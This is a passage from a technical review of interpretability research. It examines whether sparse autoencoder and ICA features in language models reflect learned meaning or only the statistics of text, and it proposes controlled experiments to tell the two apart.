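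However, dependence on the text is a weak test, because random networks also pass it. The versions with re-randomised weights resembled the trained network more closely than the version from before training did. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because training changes the size of the weights and their randomisation preserves the new size. Both re-randomised versions therefore retain some effects of training, and the one with trained embeddings also keeps whatever those embeddings encode about which words are related.

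By contrast, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues found in 2023 that auto-interpretability scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one, according to Heap and colleagues. The two results may be compatible, because Heap and colleagues also found that random versions of their smallest models scored lower than the trained ones, and the gap narrowed as the models grew.

Dictionary size might partly explain this trend, but it is unlikely to be the whole reason. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. With 64 entries per dimension, the smallest model's dictionary has 32,768 entries, too few to give every token its own, while the largest model's has 262,144. However, when Heap and colleagues varied the dictionary for a model with 768 dimensions from about 12,000 to 98,000 entries, the ranking of the trained and random versions stayed the same. The one-layer study also used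 different activations and a different SAE, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the network's size.

### Features tied to one token

Heap and colleagues give examples of the features an SAE finds in a random network. One feature from the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model is active on *trainers*, whether the word means sports coaches, shoes or practice equipment. Others are active on *papers*, on *Fest* in the names of festivals, or on the letters *lat* in both *latimes* and *Dovlatov*.

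To measure how common such features are, the researchers took each feature's top examples and calculated the share $p_t$ of its total activity that fell on each distinct token $t$. The *token entropy* is

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t.$$

The entropy is 0 if all the activity falls on one token and 3 if it is spread evenly over eight. In trained networks, the average entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent less word-specific information. In random networks, it was generally lower and did not rise like this. The control had high entropy throughout because its features were active on unrelated tokens.

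High entropy alone therefore doesn't show that a feature is abstract. But some features in the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model had both high entropy and a high fuzzing score, so their activity was spread over many tokens and still followed a describable rule. In the random versions, fuzzing scores tended to fall as entropy rose. Heap and colleagues conclude that only the trained networks produced more complex semantic features.

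Token entropy can also fail to reflect what a network has learned. A feature that is active on *bank* only when the text is about money has an entropy of zero, and so does a feature that is active on every *bank*, but only the first requires the network to use context. The difference between trained and random networks may therefore be larger than the difference in entropy.

The explanations are sometimes worse than the features. For one feature in a random network, the top examples contain *Stark* in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. The language model described it as responding to nouns for "individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". Someone who read only that explanation would think this simple feature represented an abstract concept. A feature's score therefore depends partly on whether the language model identifies the obvious pattern, and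 a list of written explanations could make a random network look more sophisticated than it is.

### Where a random network's sparsity comes from

Random networks keep a sparse structure that is already in the text. Number the tokens in the vocabulary and let $b_t$ be 1 if the current token is number $t$ and 0 otherwise. The network's input at that position is

$$x=\sum_t b_t e_t,$$

where $e_t$ is the token's vector. Exactly one $b_t$ is active at a time, so each is extremely sparse, even if every $e_t$ is a random vector with no meaning. This closely resembles the artificial mixtures of random directions described earlier. Later layers add to the residual stream without erasing what is there, so the token's vector can remain detectable throughout the network.

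Heap and colleagues use a toy model to show why random weights need not destroy this structure. Suppose the data are $x=Dz+\varepsilon$, where $z$ is sparse, $D$ is a dictionary and $\varepsilon$ is a little Gaussian noise. Multiplying by any matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx=(WD)z+W\varepsilon.$$

Multiplying $x$ by $W$ changes the dictionary from $D$ to $WD$ but leaves the sparse code $z$ the same. An SAE could in principle recover the same pattern of activity from $Wx$ as from $x$, unless $W$ discards too many dimensions or makes different dictionary entries hard to tell apart.

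This argument doesn't cover nonlinear layers, so the researchers tested one in simulations. They generated 256-dimensional data from 512 features, with about five active at a time, and passed it through a small random network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. They also passed Gaussian data with the same mean and spread through the network. To estimate how sparse each data set was, they measured how well SAEs could reconstruct it with a given amount of activity.

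SAEs needed much less activity for the sparse data than for the Gaussian data at the random network's input, but the difference was small at its output. The network seemed to make even Gaussian data look sparse. Word vectors and their Gaussian controls also became easier to encode sparsely after passing through a random network.

The ReLU itself is probably one source of sparsity. A standard Gaussian input has zero excess kurtosis, but the ReLU's output is zero half the time and has an excess kurtosis of about 2.4. The next layer mixes many such units, which brings individual outputs back towards a Gaussian, so we can't tell from this calculation how much sparsity survives. Heap and colleagues leave open whether random language models mainly preserve sparsity in the text or add their own.

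The source of the sparsity matters for interpretability. Sparsity preserved from the text comes from words, which readers recognise, whereas sparsity that a random layer adds to Gaussian noise comes from arbitrary weights and need not correspond to anything recognisable. The noise control is consistent with this, because its features were sparse but could not be explained, although its weights were trained rather than random. Word-like features in random networks therefore probably come more from the text than from any sparsity the architecture adds.

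This may also explain why SAEs trained on random chess networks recovered so little of the board state. A feature for a single character in the list of moves would count as interpretable in a fuzzing test, but it carries little information about where the pieces are.

### Freezing parts of the dictionary

Korznikov and colleagues tested the SAE's own learning and left the language model trained. They ran three baselines, each of which keeps part of the SAE at or near its random starting values:

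| Baseline | What stays random | What the SAE can still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder | every direction used for reconstruction | when each feature is active |
| Soft-frozen decoder | most of each such direction | when each feature is active, and limited changes to its direction |
| Frozen encoder | the weights that determine each feature's activity | the activation thresholds and the reconstruction directions |

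The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, dictionaries with 73,728 entries in 2,304 dimensions, and 500 million tokens of training text. The interpretability test had a language model explain 200 features from each SAE and then sort 100 passages per feature by whether the feature was active on them. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The sparse probing test used concepts that included professions and programming languages.

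The third test, causal editing, changes the model's activations. In a sentence about Paris, the researchers replace some feature values with those for Tokyo. The edit should make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score is the average of how well the edit changes the intended fact and how well it leaves other facts alone.

In the paper's headline comparison, the random-dictionary baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, 0.69 for probing and 0.73 for editing, while fully trained SAEs scored 0.90, 0.72 and 0.72. The baseline scores don't all come from the same baseline. The probing score matches the frozen decoder and the editing score matches the soft-frozen one, so these figures don't show that any single baseline does about as well as trained SAEs on all three measures. The table gives the results for the BatchTopK design with about 160 active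 entries per token.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

None of the baselines matches the trained SAE on every test. The frozen decoder does well at probing but poorly at editing, and the soft-frozen decoder does the reverse. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for single-feature probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Each setting had only three random seeds, so the non-significant results are weak evidence that the methods are equal.

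The editing scores should also be compared with 0.5 rather than zero. An edit that did nothing would fail to change the intended fact but leave all the others alone, so it should score about 0.5. One frozen decoder on Llama explained none of the variance and performed at chance in probing, but still scored 0.485 for editing. The fully trained SAE of the same design scored 0.527. Small gaps between the baselines and the trained SAE on Llama therefore don't show that the baselines edit well, because the trained SAE itself scores only slightly above 0.5.

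### Why a cosine of 0.8 allows a lot of learning

In the soft-frozen baseline, each decoder direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. This sounds strict, but it allows the direction to turn by 37 degrees. If $r$ is the starting direction, the SAE can learn

$$d=0.8\,r+0.6\,u,$$

where $u$ is any direction perpendicular to $r$. Suppose a concept has a direction of its own in the 2,304-dimensional space. The closest of 73,728 random starting directions will typically have a cosine of only about 0.09 with it. By turning 37 degrees towards the concept, that entry can reach a cosine of 0.67.

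Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an entry has less than a one in $10^{300}$ chance of being able to match a given concept direction exactly. That is correct for random directions in so many dimensions, but an SAE may not need exact matches to have useful features. Their experiments with other limits show how much turning an entry even slightly can change the result.

| Minimum cosine with the start | Largest turn | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Editing |
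|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0° | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 0.90 | 26° | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.80 | 37° | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| No limit | any | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The frozen decoder in this table starts from uniformly random directions. In the previous table, the directions were drawn from a Gaussian with the same covariance as the activations, so that decoder kept some information about the data. Letting the directions turn by just 18 degrees recovers most of the editing score, which suggests that much of this score depends on small learned adjustments. These adjustments hardly change the single-feature probing score.

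Korznikov and colleagues chose the soft limit because ordinary SAEs also seemed to stay near their starting points. After 5% of training, one SAE explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its directions had turned relatively little. They call this *lazy training*, and it could help explain why different seeds give different features. But it can't fully explain how every SAE trains. Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs on Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features, and almost none would have matched if their directions had stayed where they started.

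### The encoder as the stricter test

Interpretability and probing scores depend on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. Both frozen-decoder baselines train the encoder without constraints. They show that a feature's activity can follow a describable pattern even if its reconstruction direction is random, but they don't show that random patterns of activity are interpretable.

The frozen encoder is a more direct test of that claim. Each of its features is a random direction in the activations with a learned threshold. Only about 30% of the BatchTopK features reached an accuracy above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90. Some of the features above 0.7 matched abstract themes, including "words expressing kindness and positive traits", though the researchers picked their examples from the highest-scoring features.

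Both SAEs had about 160 active entries out of 73,728, so the average feature was active on about 0.2% of tokens. An on/off variable that is active this rarely has an excess kurtosis of about 456. Random directions with a high threshold did much worse than learned ones, though they should have done nearly as well if sparse activity were enough to make a feature readable.

The result is compatible with a more careful version of the statistical explanation. A high threshold can make the activity on any direction sparse, even if the scores follow a bell curve. The scores have a long tail before any threshold only if the activations are distributed that way, and Liu and Han found such tails along the directions in SAE dictionaries but not along random ones. But Korznikov and colleagues don't report the kurtosis of their features before or after the threshold, and their comparison doesn't show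 whether the learned directions did better because of their distribution or because they had a meaning in the network.

The 30% is large enough to support a limited role for the reader explanation. Nearby activations have similar scores on any direction, as in BERT, so a random direction with a high threshold may select a cluster of related tokens. A label for that cluster can then predict new cases in the same corpus.

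### How small a difference the scores can detect

A gap of 0.03 between a trained SAE and a baseline could be real or come from the scoring procedure. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined SAEBench, the standard set of tests from which Korznikov and colleagues took their probing and editing scores. Chanin scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds and calculated how far apart two single scores must be to count as reliably different. His SAE was trained on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B.

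| Test | Trained SAE minus best baseline | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.03 | 0.016 |
| Probing, one feature | 0.03 | 0.035 |
| Probing, five features | 0.05 | 0.012 |
| Editing | −0.01 | 0.004 |

By this standard, the difference in single-feature probing is too small to interpret from one run, but the trained SAE's lead with five features is clear. Its lead in interpretability is probably real too, although Korznikov and colleagues sampled only 200 features per SAE and their scores may be noisier than Chanin's. The threshold is too low for editing because it covers only the noise from scoring one SAE repeatedly. The trained SAE's editing score also varied across seeds, with a standard deviation of about 0.05, so the baseline's lead of 0.01 means very little.

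A test with low noise can still be invalid, so Chanin also used the artificial data from SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known. Single-feature probing ranked SAEs in roughly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.70 between the probing score and how closely the dictionary matched the true features. But probes with 16 features were over 99% accurate for almost every trained SAE, even though the average cosine between learned and true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Two SAEs can therefore both get nearly perfect scores with 16-feature probes even when one has learned much better features.

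Chanin could not check the auto-interpretability score in this way because artificial features have no text to explain. It is therefore the hardest score to test against a known answer, even though it is the one most often used as evidence that features are meaningful.

As the previous section described, Liu and Han found that ICA did better than SAEs on targeted probe perturbation when they removed few features. Chanin also examined this test and found that, at its usual setting, its scores had no correlation with the true quality of SAEs. When the test removed 50 or more features, the scores fell as the SAEs trained. He recommends against using it, so ICA's advantage there shouldn't count for much.

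### Do the data explain the features?

The data explain much of why SAEs find features that respond to a single word. In the fully randomised networks, neither the token vectors nor the layers contain learned meanings, but an SAE still finds features that people can name. These features disappear when each token no longer has a fixed vector. Selection by statistics predicts this result, because each token appears rarely and always has the same direction. People can easily name the feature because it responds to a word they already know.

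The same reasoning doesn't apply to features such as the financial direction in GPT-2. Heap and colleagues found no sign that random networks produce features that cover many tokens and still follow a clear rule, so the statistics of the text are apparently not enough to produce them. As with the chess networks, training has to produce the representation before an SAE can find it.

Two networks can have the same average score even when this difference in what their features represent is large. Suppose every feature in a random network responds to a single token, and the average score is 0.85. Suppose 60% of the features in a trained network also respond to single tokens and score 0.90, while the other 40% depend on context, are harder to explain, and score 0.775. The trained network's average is also 0.85. A network with more abstract features could even score lower than the random one.

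Both groups now describe their results as a problem with measurement. Heap and colleagues earlier titled their paper *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, but the current title refers to the metrics. Korznikov and colleagues first concluded that current SAEs do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. In their revised paper, they call the findings "a critique of current evaluation methodology" and not a verdict against SAEs in general.

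The tests with frozen dictionaries all used activations from a trained network, so they can't show that text statistics alone explain the features. The tests with random networks can show this, but only for features simple enough to exist without learning. For other features, a high auto-interpretability score is good evidence that the feature depends on the text in a describable way, but very weak evidence about why the method found it.

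## Experiments that could separate statistics from meaning

In ordinary text, meaning and long tails usually occur together, so sorting components by kurtosis afterwards, as with the labels from Liu and Han, can't show how readable a meaningful feature would be without its long tail. To find out, researchers would have to change statistics and meaning separately, as Zietlow and colleagues did for images when they altered the pixels and kept the labels.

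### A crossed design

Suppose researchers insert a group of words into the training text of a small language model. The group is either coherent, such as the names of foods, or arbitrary, such as *ladle*, *treaty*, *walrus* and other nouns drawn at random. It makes up either 1% or 21% of the nouns in the corpus. The researchers build a separate corpus and train a separate model for each of the four combinations. They then record each model's activations at every noun and run ICA or an SAE on them. They use only nouns because hardly any coherent group could make up a fifth of all the words in a text.

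Group membership is an on/off variable whose excess kurtosis is 95 when the group makes up 1% of the data and almost exactly zero when it makes up 21%. The common group should also be hard to find with FastICA's usual measure, the average of $\log\cosh$, which is 0.367 for the common group, close to the 0.375 of a Gaussian, and 0.10 for the rare group.

Using a separate corpus for each common group avoids correlated memberships. If two such groups shared a corpus, no noun could belong to both, so their memberships would have a correlation of −0.27. As with deposits and withdrawals, ICA components could not then match both groups exactly, even if kurtosis were no obstacle.

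The coherent and arbitrary words also need to match in other properties. *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings* (2015) shows how to control such properties by editing the training text. Wilson and Schakel trained 100-dimensional word2vec vectors on 482 million words of Wikipedia. In one experiment, they replaced every occurrence of a word with one of several invented words, which then had nearly the same contexts but different frequencies. In another, they gave seven invented words the same frequency but varied the share of each word's occurrences placed at random in the corpus, from none to all.

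The vectors grew roughly linearly with frequency and shrank roughly linearly with random placement. When an invented word had only random contexts, its vector was almost perpendicular to that of the version with none. The planted food words would therefore probably have longer vectors if their contexts were more distinctive than those of the arbitrary words, and researchers could mistake an effect of length for an effect of meaning. Each arbitrary word should match a food word in frequency, vector length and distinctiveness of contexts. The contexts themselves can't be identical, because words that all appear in the same contexts would form a coherent group for the network.

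The researchers would measure *recovery* and a *rating*. To measure recovery, which requires no human readers, they would pick the component that best separates the group's nouns from other nouns and test it on new text. For the rating, people who don't know what was planted would read the component's top examples, judge how clear the pattern is, and write a label. The label would then have to predict the component's activity on members of the group that were missing from those examples. For example, the label "names of foods" would cover *radish* even if the word was missing, but a list of the words already seen would not.

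Each cell below gives the predicted recovery by ICA, followed by the predicted rating.

| Explanation | Coherent, 1% | Arbitrary, 1% | Coherent, 21% | Arbitrary, 21% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection by statistics | found; clear | found; unclear | missed; unclear | missed; unclear |
| Selection by meaning | found; clear | missed; unclear | found; clear | missed; unclear |
| Structure the network learned | found; clear | mostly missed; unclear | may be found; clear if found | mostly missed; unclear |
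| Design of the method | varies with settings; clear if found | varies with settings; unclear | varies with settings; clear if found | varies with settings; unclear |
| Ease of finding patterns | no prediction; clear | no prediction; clear | no prediction; less clear | no prediction; less clear |

Rare arbitrary groups and common coherent groups are the most informative, because the statistical and semantic explanations predict opposite results for them. Suppose ICA recovered 90% of the rare coherent groups, 80% of the rare arbitrary ones, 20% of the common coherent ones and 10% of the common arbitrary ones. Rarity would then raise recovery by 70 percentage points and coherence by 10. With 100 groups of each kind, the standard error of the coherence effect would be about 3.5 points, so the experiment could detect that effect. The experiment would require 400 small models.

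If readers find patterns everywhere, they should also rate the rare arbitrary groups as clear, but their labels should fail on the missing words.

The predictions about rarity don't apply to SAEs, because their reconstruction error gives common features an advantage. In *Position* (2025), TopK SAEs trained separately on Pythia 160M agreed more closely on frequently active features than on rare ones. A cleaner experiment for SAEs would compare coherent and arbitrary groups with the same frequency.

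A group that supplies 21% of nouns needs more words, or more frequent ones, than a group that supplies 1%, so the two versions would differ in more than rarity. Researchers could avoid this by training only on the common version and then discarding a random 96% of the group's activations before running ICA. The group would then make up 1% of the remaining activations, but the model and word vectors would be unchanged. The same method would work without any training for a concept that an existing model already represents, such as money in GPT-2.

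No published study of a language model appears to have carried out the proposed crossed design. Wilson and Schakel's experiments are the closest precedent, but they varied single words and didn't search for features.

### When meaning changes the statistics

If ICA recovered more coherent groups than arbitrary ones, this would not yet show that it favours meaning. Training may give food words a shared direction and leave the arbitrary words scattered. Suppose group membership accounts for a share $r$ of the variance along the best direction for the group, and the rest of the variance is independent Gaussian noise. The scores then have excess kurtosis

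$$\kappa = r^2\,\kappa_{\text{group}}.$$

For a group with a frequency of 1%, the excess kurtosis is 24 if $r$ is 0.5 and 3.8 if $r$ is 0.2. ICA could find the coherent group more easily because of its high kurtosis, but the kurtosis is high only because the words belong together.

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) attributes the arrangement of related concepts in language models to which words occur together. As a control, it shuffles the vectors among the places in a hierarchy. This preserves the vectors and all the similarities between them but breaks their link to the named concepts.

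Planted groups could also vary in how arbitrary they are. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) does something similar with pairs of related words in word2vec, comparing real pairs with pairs shuffled within a category, pairs from mismatched categories, and pairs that include random words. A planted group could be half foods and half tools, so that its members would share some directions without forming a category people recognise.

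A model's activations can reflect even an arbitrary grouping if the text makes it relevant. *Context Is King* (2026) describes prompts that impose a scrambled order on familiar items. Out of 5,040 possible orders of seven items, the imposed order was among the 15 that best fitted the arrangement of the model's activations.

In the planted corpora, for example, the invented word *zub* could follow every noun in the planted group, whether the group is coherent or arbitrary. The model would then predict *zub* better if it represented which nouns belong to the group. After training, the researchers would use their labels to measure $r$ and compare only groups with similar $r$.

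Researchers could also add a vector of a chosen length directly to the activations of the arbitrary group. *SharedSAE* (2026) tests recovery of 512 concepts planted in entirely artificial activations, but those data contain no text, so they can't be used to compare coherent and arbitrary groups.

If coherent and arbitrary groups with the same rate and $r$ were equally easy to recover, the method itself would not be biased toward meaningful groups. Any advantage coherent groups had before rate and $r$ were matched would then come from what the network learned.

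### Directions with the same kurtosis

An easier test would use existing models to check whether ICA components are easier to interpret than other directions with the same kurtosis. Unlike Liu and Han's annotators, the raters would see both kinds of direction, in random order and without knowing the kurtosis.

Random directions make poor controls because their scores are close to Gaussian. Researchers could instead mix two ICA components in equal parts. If the components are independent and each has a kurtosis of 60, the mixture has a kurtosis of 30, and researchers can compare it with a single component of the same kurtosis.

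If a long tail is enough to make a direction interpretable, the mixtures and the single components should receive similar ratings. If it also matters that the direction is a peak in non-Gaussianity, as ICA's components are, the single components should be rated higher, because a mixture's top examples come from two unrelated themes. Raters who see a pattern in any set of examples would also rate both highly.

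A mixture of a financial component and a Turkish one can be accurately labelled "finance or Turkish", so the researchers would have to decide in advance whether such labels count. The mixtures also contain only directions ICA had already found, so they may be more interpretable than other directions with the same kurtosis.

Matching can also hide a real difference. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), researchers compared the most and least stable SAE features of a protein model, after matching them for how often they were active, and found no difference. The matching had left them with frequently active features, almost none of which had a clear interpretation. They then sampled 150 less active features in three frequency bands. A study matched on kurtosis should likewise cover several bands, including kurtosis below about 10, where Liu and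 Han's annotators were most likely to fail.

No published study appears to have made this comparison in a language model. Korznikov and colleagues came close with their frozen encoders, but those encoders matched trained SAEs only in the number of active features.

### Gaussian copies of the activations

Researchers could also remove the non-Gaussian structure and see which features survive. They would measure the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of a model's activations and generate artificial ones,

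$$\tilde x=\mu+\Sigma^{1/2}\nu,$$

where $\nu$ is a vector of independent standard Gaussian values. This is the activation version of the Gaussian image controls. ICA and SAEs would then learn directions from the copies. Because no text lies behind an artificial activation, readers would have to judge these directions by their scores on real activations.

If the statistical explanation is right, ICA directions learned from the copies will be no more readable than random directions. SAE directions could be somewhat more readable, because the copies keep the principal components, which a sparsity penalty can favour. If directions learned from the copies were as readable as features learned from real activations, non-Gaussian structure could not be the reason those features are readable.

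Some networks learn the same way from Gaussian copies. According to *The dynamics of representation learning in shallow, non-linear autoencoders* (2022), a theory based only on covariances accurately predicted the error of small autoencoders throughout their training on 10,000 photographs. These networks had two to six hidden units, so the result is weak evidence about large dictionaries with a sparsity constraint. But it is a good reason to run the Gaussian control instead of assuming that any learned feature depends on non-Gaussian structure.

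Gaussian copies would also make reconstruction scores easier to interpret. *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (2023) reports that sparse codes with eight dictionary entries per dimension explained over 90% of the variance in several models' embeddings. Part of such a score can come from the covariance alone, since a few high-variance directions are easy to reconstruct. Reconstructing a Gaussian copy in the same way would measure that part.

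In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) generated copies of this kind from 32,000 activations, though for a different purpose. They moved an early activation of GPT-2 Small towards a target in steps of length 0.5 and recorded when the final layer's activation changed most sharply. The targets were real activations, Gaussian copies, or combinations of SAE features.

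| Target | Average step with the sharpest change |
|---|---|
| Real activation | 41.1 |
| SAE features matched for how often they are active | 49.6 |
| SAE features also matched for the angles between them | 43.5 |
| Gaussian copy | 52.5 |

GPT-2's output changed sooner when an activation was moved towards another real activation than when it was moved towards a synthetic one with the same mean and covariance. Combinations of SAE features resembled real activations more closely if the angles between the features were realistic, so matching the frequencies of individual features was not enough. But Lee and Heimersheim (2024) point out in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* that moving towards a target also means moving away from the starting activation, which changes the output a good deal by itself. When they used the difference between two unrelated activations as the direction,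 real activations and Gaussian copies had almost the same average effect. They worked at a later layer and measured the output differently, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

Neither team ran ICA or trained an SAE on the copies, so the main prediction remains untested. As with phase scrambling, even a clear result could show only that non-Gaussian structure is necessary for finding readable features, not that the method ignores meaning.

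### Measuring the kurtosis of known concepts

Researchers can also start from meaning, using texts that people have labelled for a concept and fitting a linear probe to find the concept's direction. They then measure the kurtosis of ordinary text's scores along that direction and check whether ICA found a component that detects the concept. If ICA selects by statistics, it should find the concepts with long-tailed scores and miss those with nearly Gaussian scores, even if the probe detects both equally well.

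The kurtosis of a probe's scores depends on noise as well as on how rare the concept is. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one, and the concept shifts that curve by $\Delta$. If a fraction $p$ of the examples contain the concept, then

$$\kappa=\frac{\Delta^4\,q\,(1-6q)}{(1+q\Delta^2)^2},\qquad q=p(1-p).$$

With $\Delta=4$, a threshold halfway between the two curves correctly classifies about 98% of examples both with and without the concept, but the kurtosis is modest at every rate.

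| Concept present in | Kurtosis without noise | Kurtosis with $\Delta=4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of examples | 995 | 0.2 |
| 1% | 95 | 1.8 |
| 3% | 28 | 2.9 |
| 10% | 5.1 | 1.8 |
| 21% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | −2 | −1.3 |

With this much noise, a concept present in 0.1% of examples contributes so little to the variance that the distribution along its direction looks almost Gaussian. ICA could therefore miss concepts that are too rare as well as those that are too common.

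The bell curves in this model are probably a reasonable approximation. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) examined GPT-2's activations separately for each class in labelled data, including a set with 14 topics. Within a class, a neuron's activations were close to Gaussian, and the curves for different classes moved apart in deeper layers. However, the paper measured single neurons, not directions fitted to a concept.

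Two studies have measured the shape of scores along labelled directions, with different results. In *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026), scores along most probe directions were largely Gaussian across eight combinations of model, layer and concept domain. Most of the high-kurtosis cases came from one data set about sycophantic lying. *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities* (2026), which covered 36 models, including 18 language models, used the average activation of each class as a direction and found markedly heavy tails. Its theory assumed Gaussian scores and had to be corrected for each model. The size of the correction had a correlation of 0.90 with the heaviness of the tails.

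The nearly Gaussian probes could be a serious problem for the statistical explanation, because people chose those concepts for their meaning. But the kurtosis along a probe direction depends on how often the concept appears in the test data, and many probe data sets contain equal numbers of positive and negative examples. In the table, the direction with $\Delta=4$ has a kurtosis of −1.3 in a balanced set and 1.8 in text where the concept appears 1% of the time. With many classes, each class is usually rare, which may help explain the heavier tails along class averages. A fair test has to measure kurtosis on text in which the concepts are as common as in the data used to fit ICA.

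Sun and Stolfo's dense features suggest some concepts to include, such as the first letter of a word. In a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, the entry for R was active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affected most began with R. An on/off variable that is active 16% of the time has an excess kurtosis of only 1.4. A narrower entry for words beginning with *Br* was active on 0.6% of tokens, which gives an excess kurtosis of about 160. Both concepts are easy to describe, so comparing how well ICA finds each would be a simple test.

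The design's main weakness is that people choose the concepts. Labelled data sets tend to cover topics, sentiment and honesty, not letters or positions in a paragraph. A probe may also detect something that merely accompanies the label. Published studies seem to have measured the tails but not checked whether ICA misses labelled concepts whose scores are close to Gaussian.

### Effects on the model's output

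A feature might also count as real because the network uses it, regardless of whether people find it interpretable. Researchers test this by changing an activation along the feature's direction and measuring how much the model's predictions change. Directions with high variance are likely to have larger effects, so the feature needs to be compared with control directions of similar variance.

Lee and Heimersheim show how much the choice of control matters. They pushed activations in the middle of GPT-2 Small along various directions, at about 2 million token positions, and measured the change in next-token probabilities. One control used uniformly random directions, and the other used differences between pairs of Gaussian copies, which point more often along directions where real activations vary a lot. For example, if half the dimensions of a large space had variance 9 and the other half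 variance 1, the average variance along a direction would be 5 for the uniform control and about 8.2 for the Gaussian one.

For all three types of SAE studied, SAE features changed the output more than uniformly random directions did. Compared with a Gaussian control that matched the overall covariance, features had larger effects in some SAEs and smaller effects in others. Evidence that SAE features matter more than random directions may therefore partly reflect the features' variance. Within each type, features from sparser SAEs had larger effects, as expected if sparsity helps to find directions the network uses. But the control did not match the variance of each feature, so the features of sparser SAEs may simply have had higher variance.

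More surprisingly, the features of the basic end-to-end SAE had the smallest effects at similar sparsity, even though end-to-end SAEs are trained to preserve the model's output. Lee and Heimersheim suspect that these features point more evenly in all directions. If so, their small effects would again be due to variance.

Causal tests also measure something different from interpretability. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) describes a small model that generates arithmetic-like expressions. One of the model's SAE features was active when exactly one more expression was needed to complete the sequence, so it had a clear meaning. Setting the feature to zero, or to its largest positive or negative value, did not change what the model generated.

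Features can also affect the output without having a fixed meaning that a single label could describe well. Sun and Stolfo studied pairs of opposite dense features that seemed to track the current topic of a text. They steered Gemma towards one feature of a pair and had a language model judge whether the continuation matched that feature's examples. For the pairs that responded best, the judge's verdict was uncertain in only 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, but in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts.

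A stricter test would pair each feature with control directions that have the same variance and kurtosis. It would also compare features that readers could label with features they could not. If the labelled features had larger effects, this would support the idea that networks tend to use directions people understand. It would not show that ICA or an SAE had selected those features for their effects, since neither method's standard objective measures them.

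*The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) describes a method that searches for directions relevant to the network's computation. In GPT-2 Small, the first four directions it found tracked a token's position in the text. The rest were harder to interpret, and the paper calls the features overall "not particularly interpretable". The inspection was brief, but the result is some evidence that choosing directions for their role in the computation is not enough to make them interpretable.
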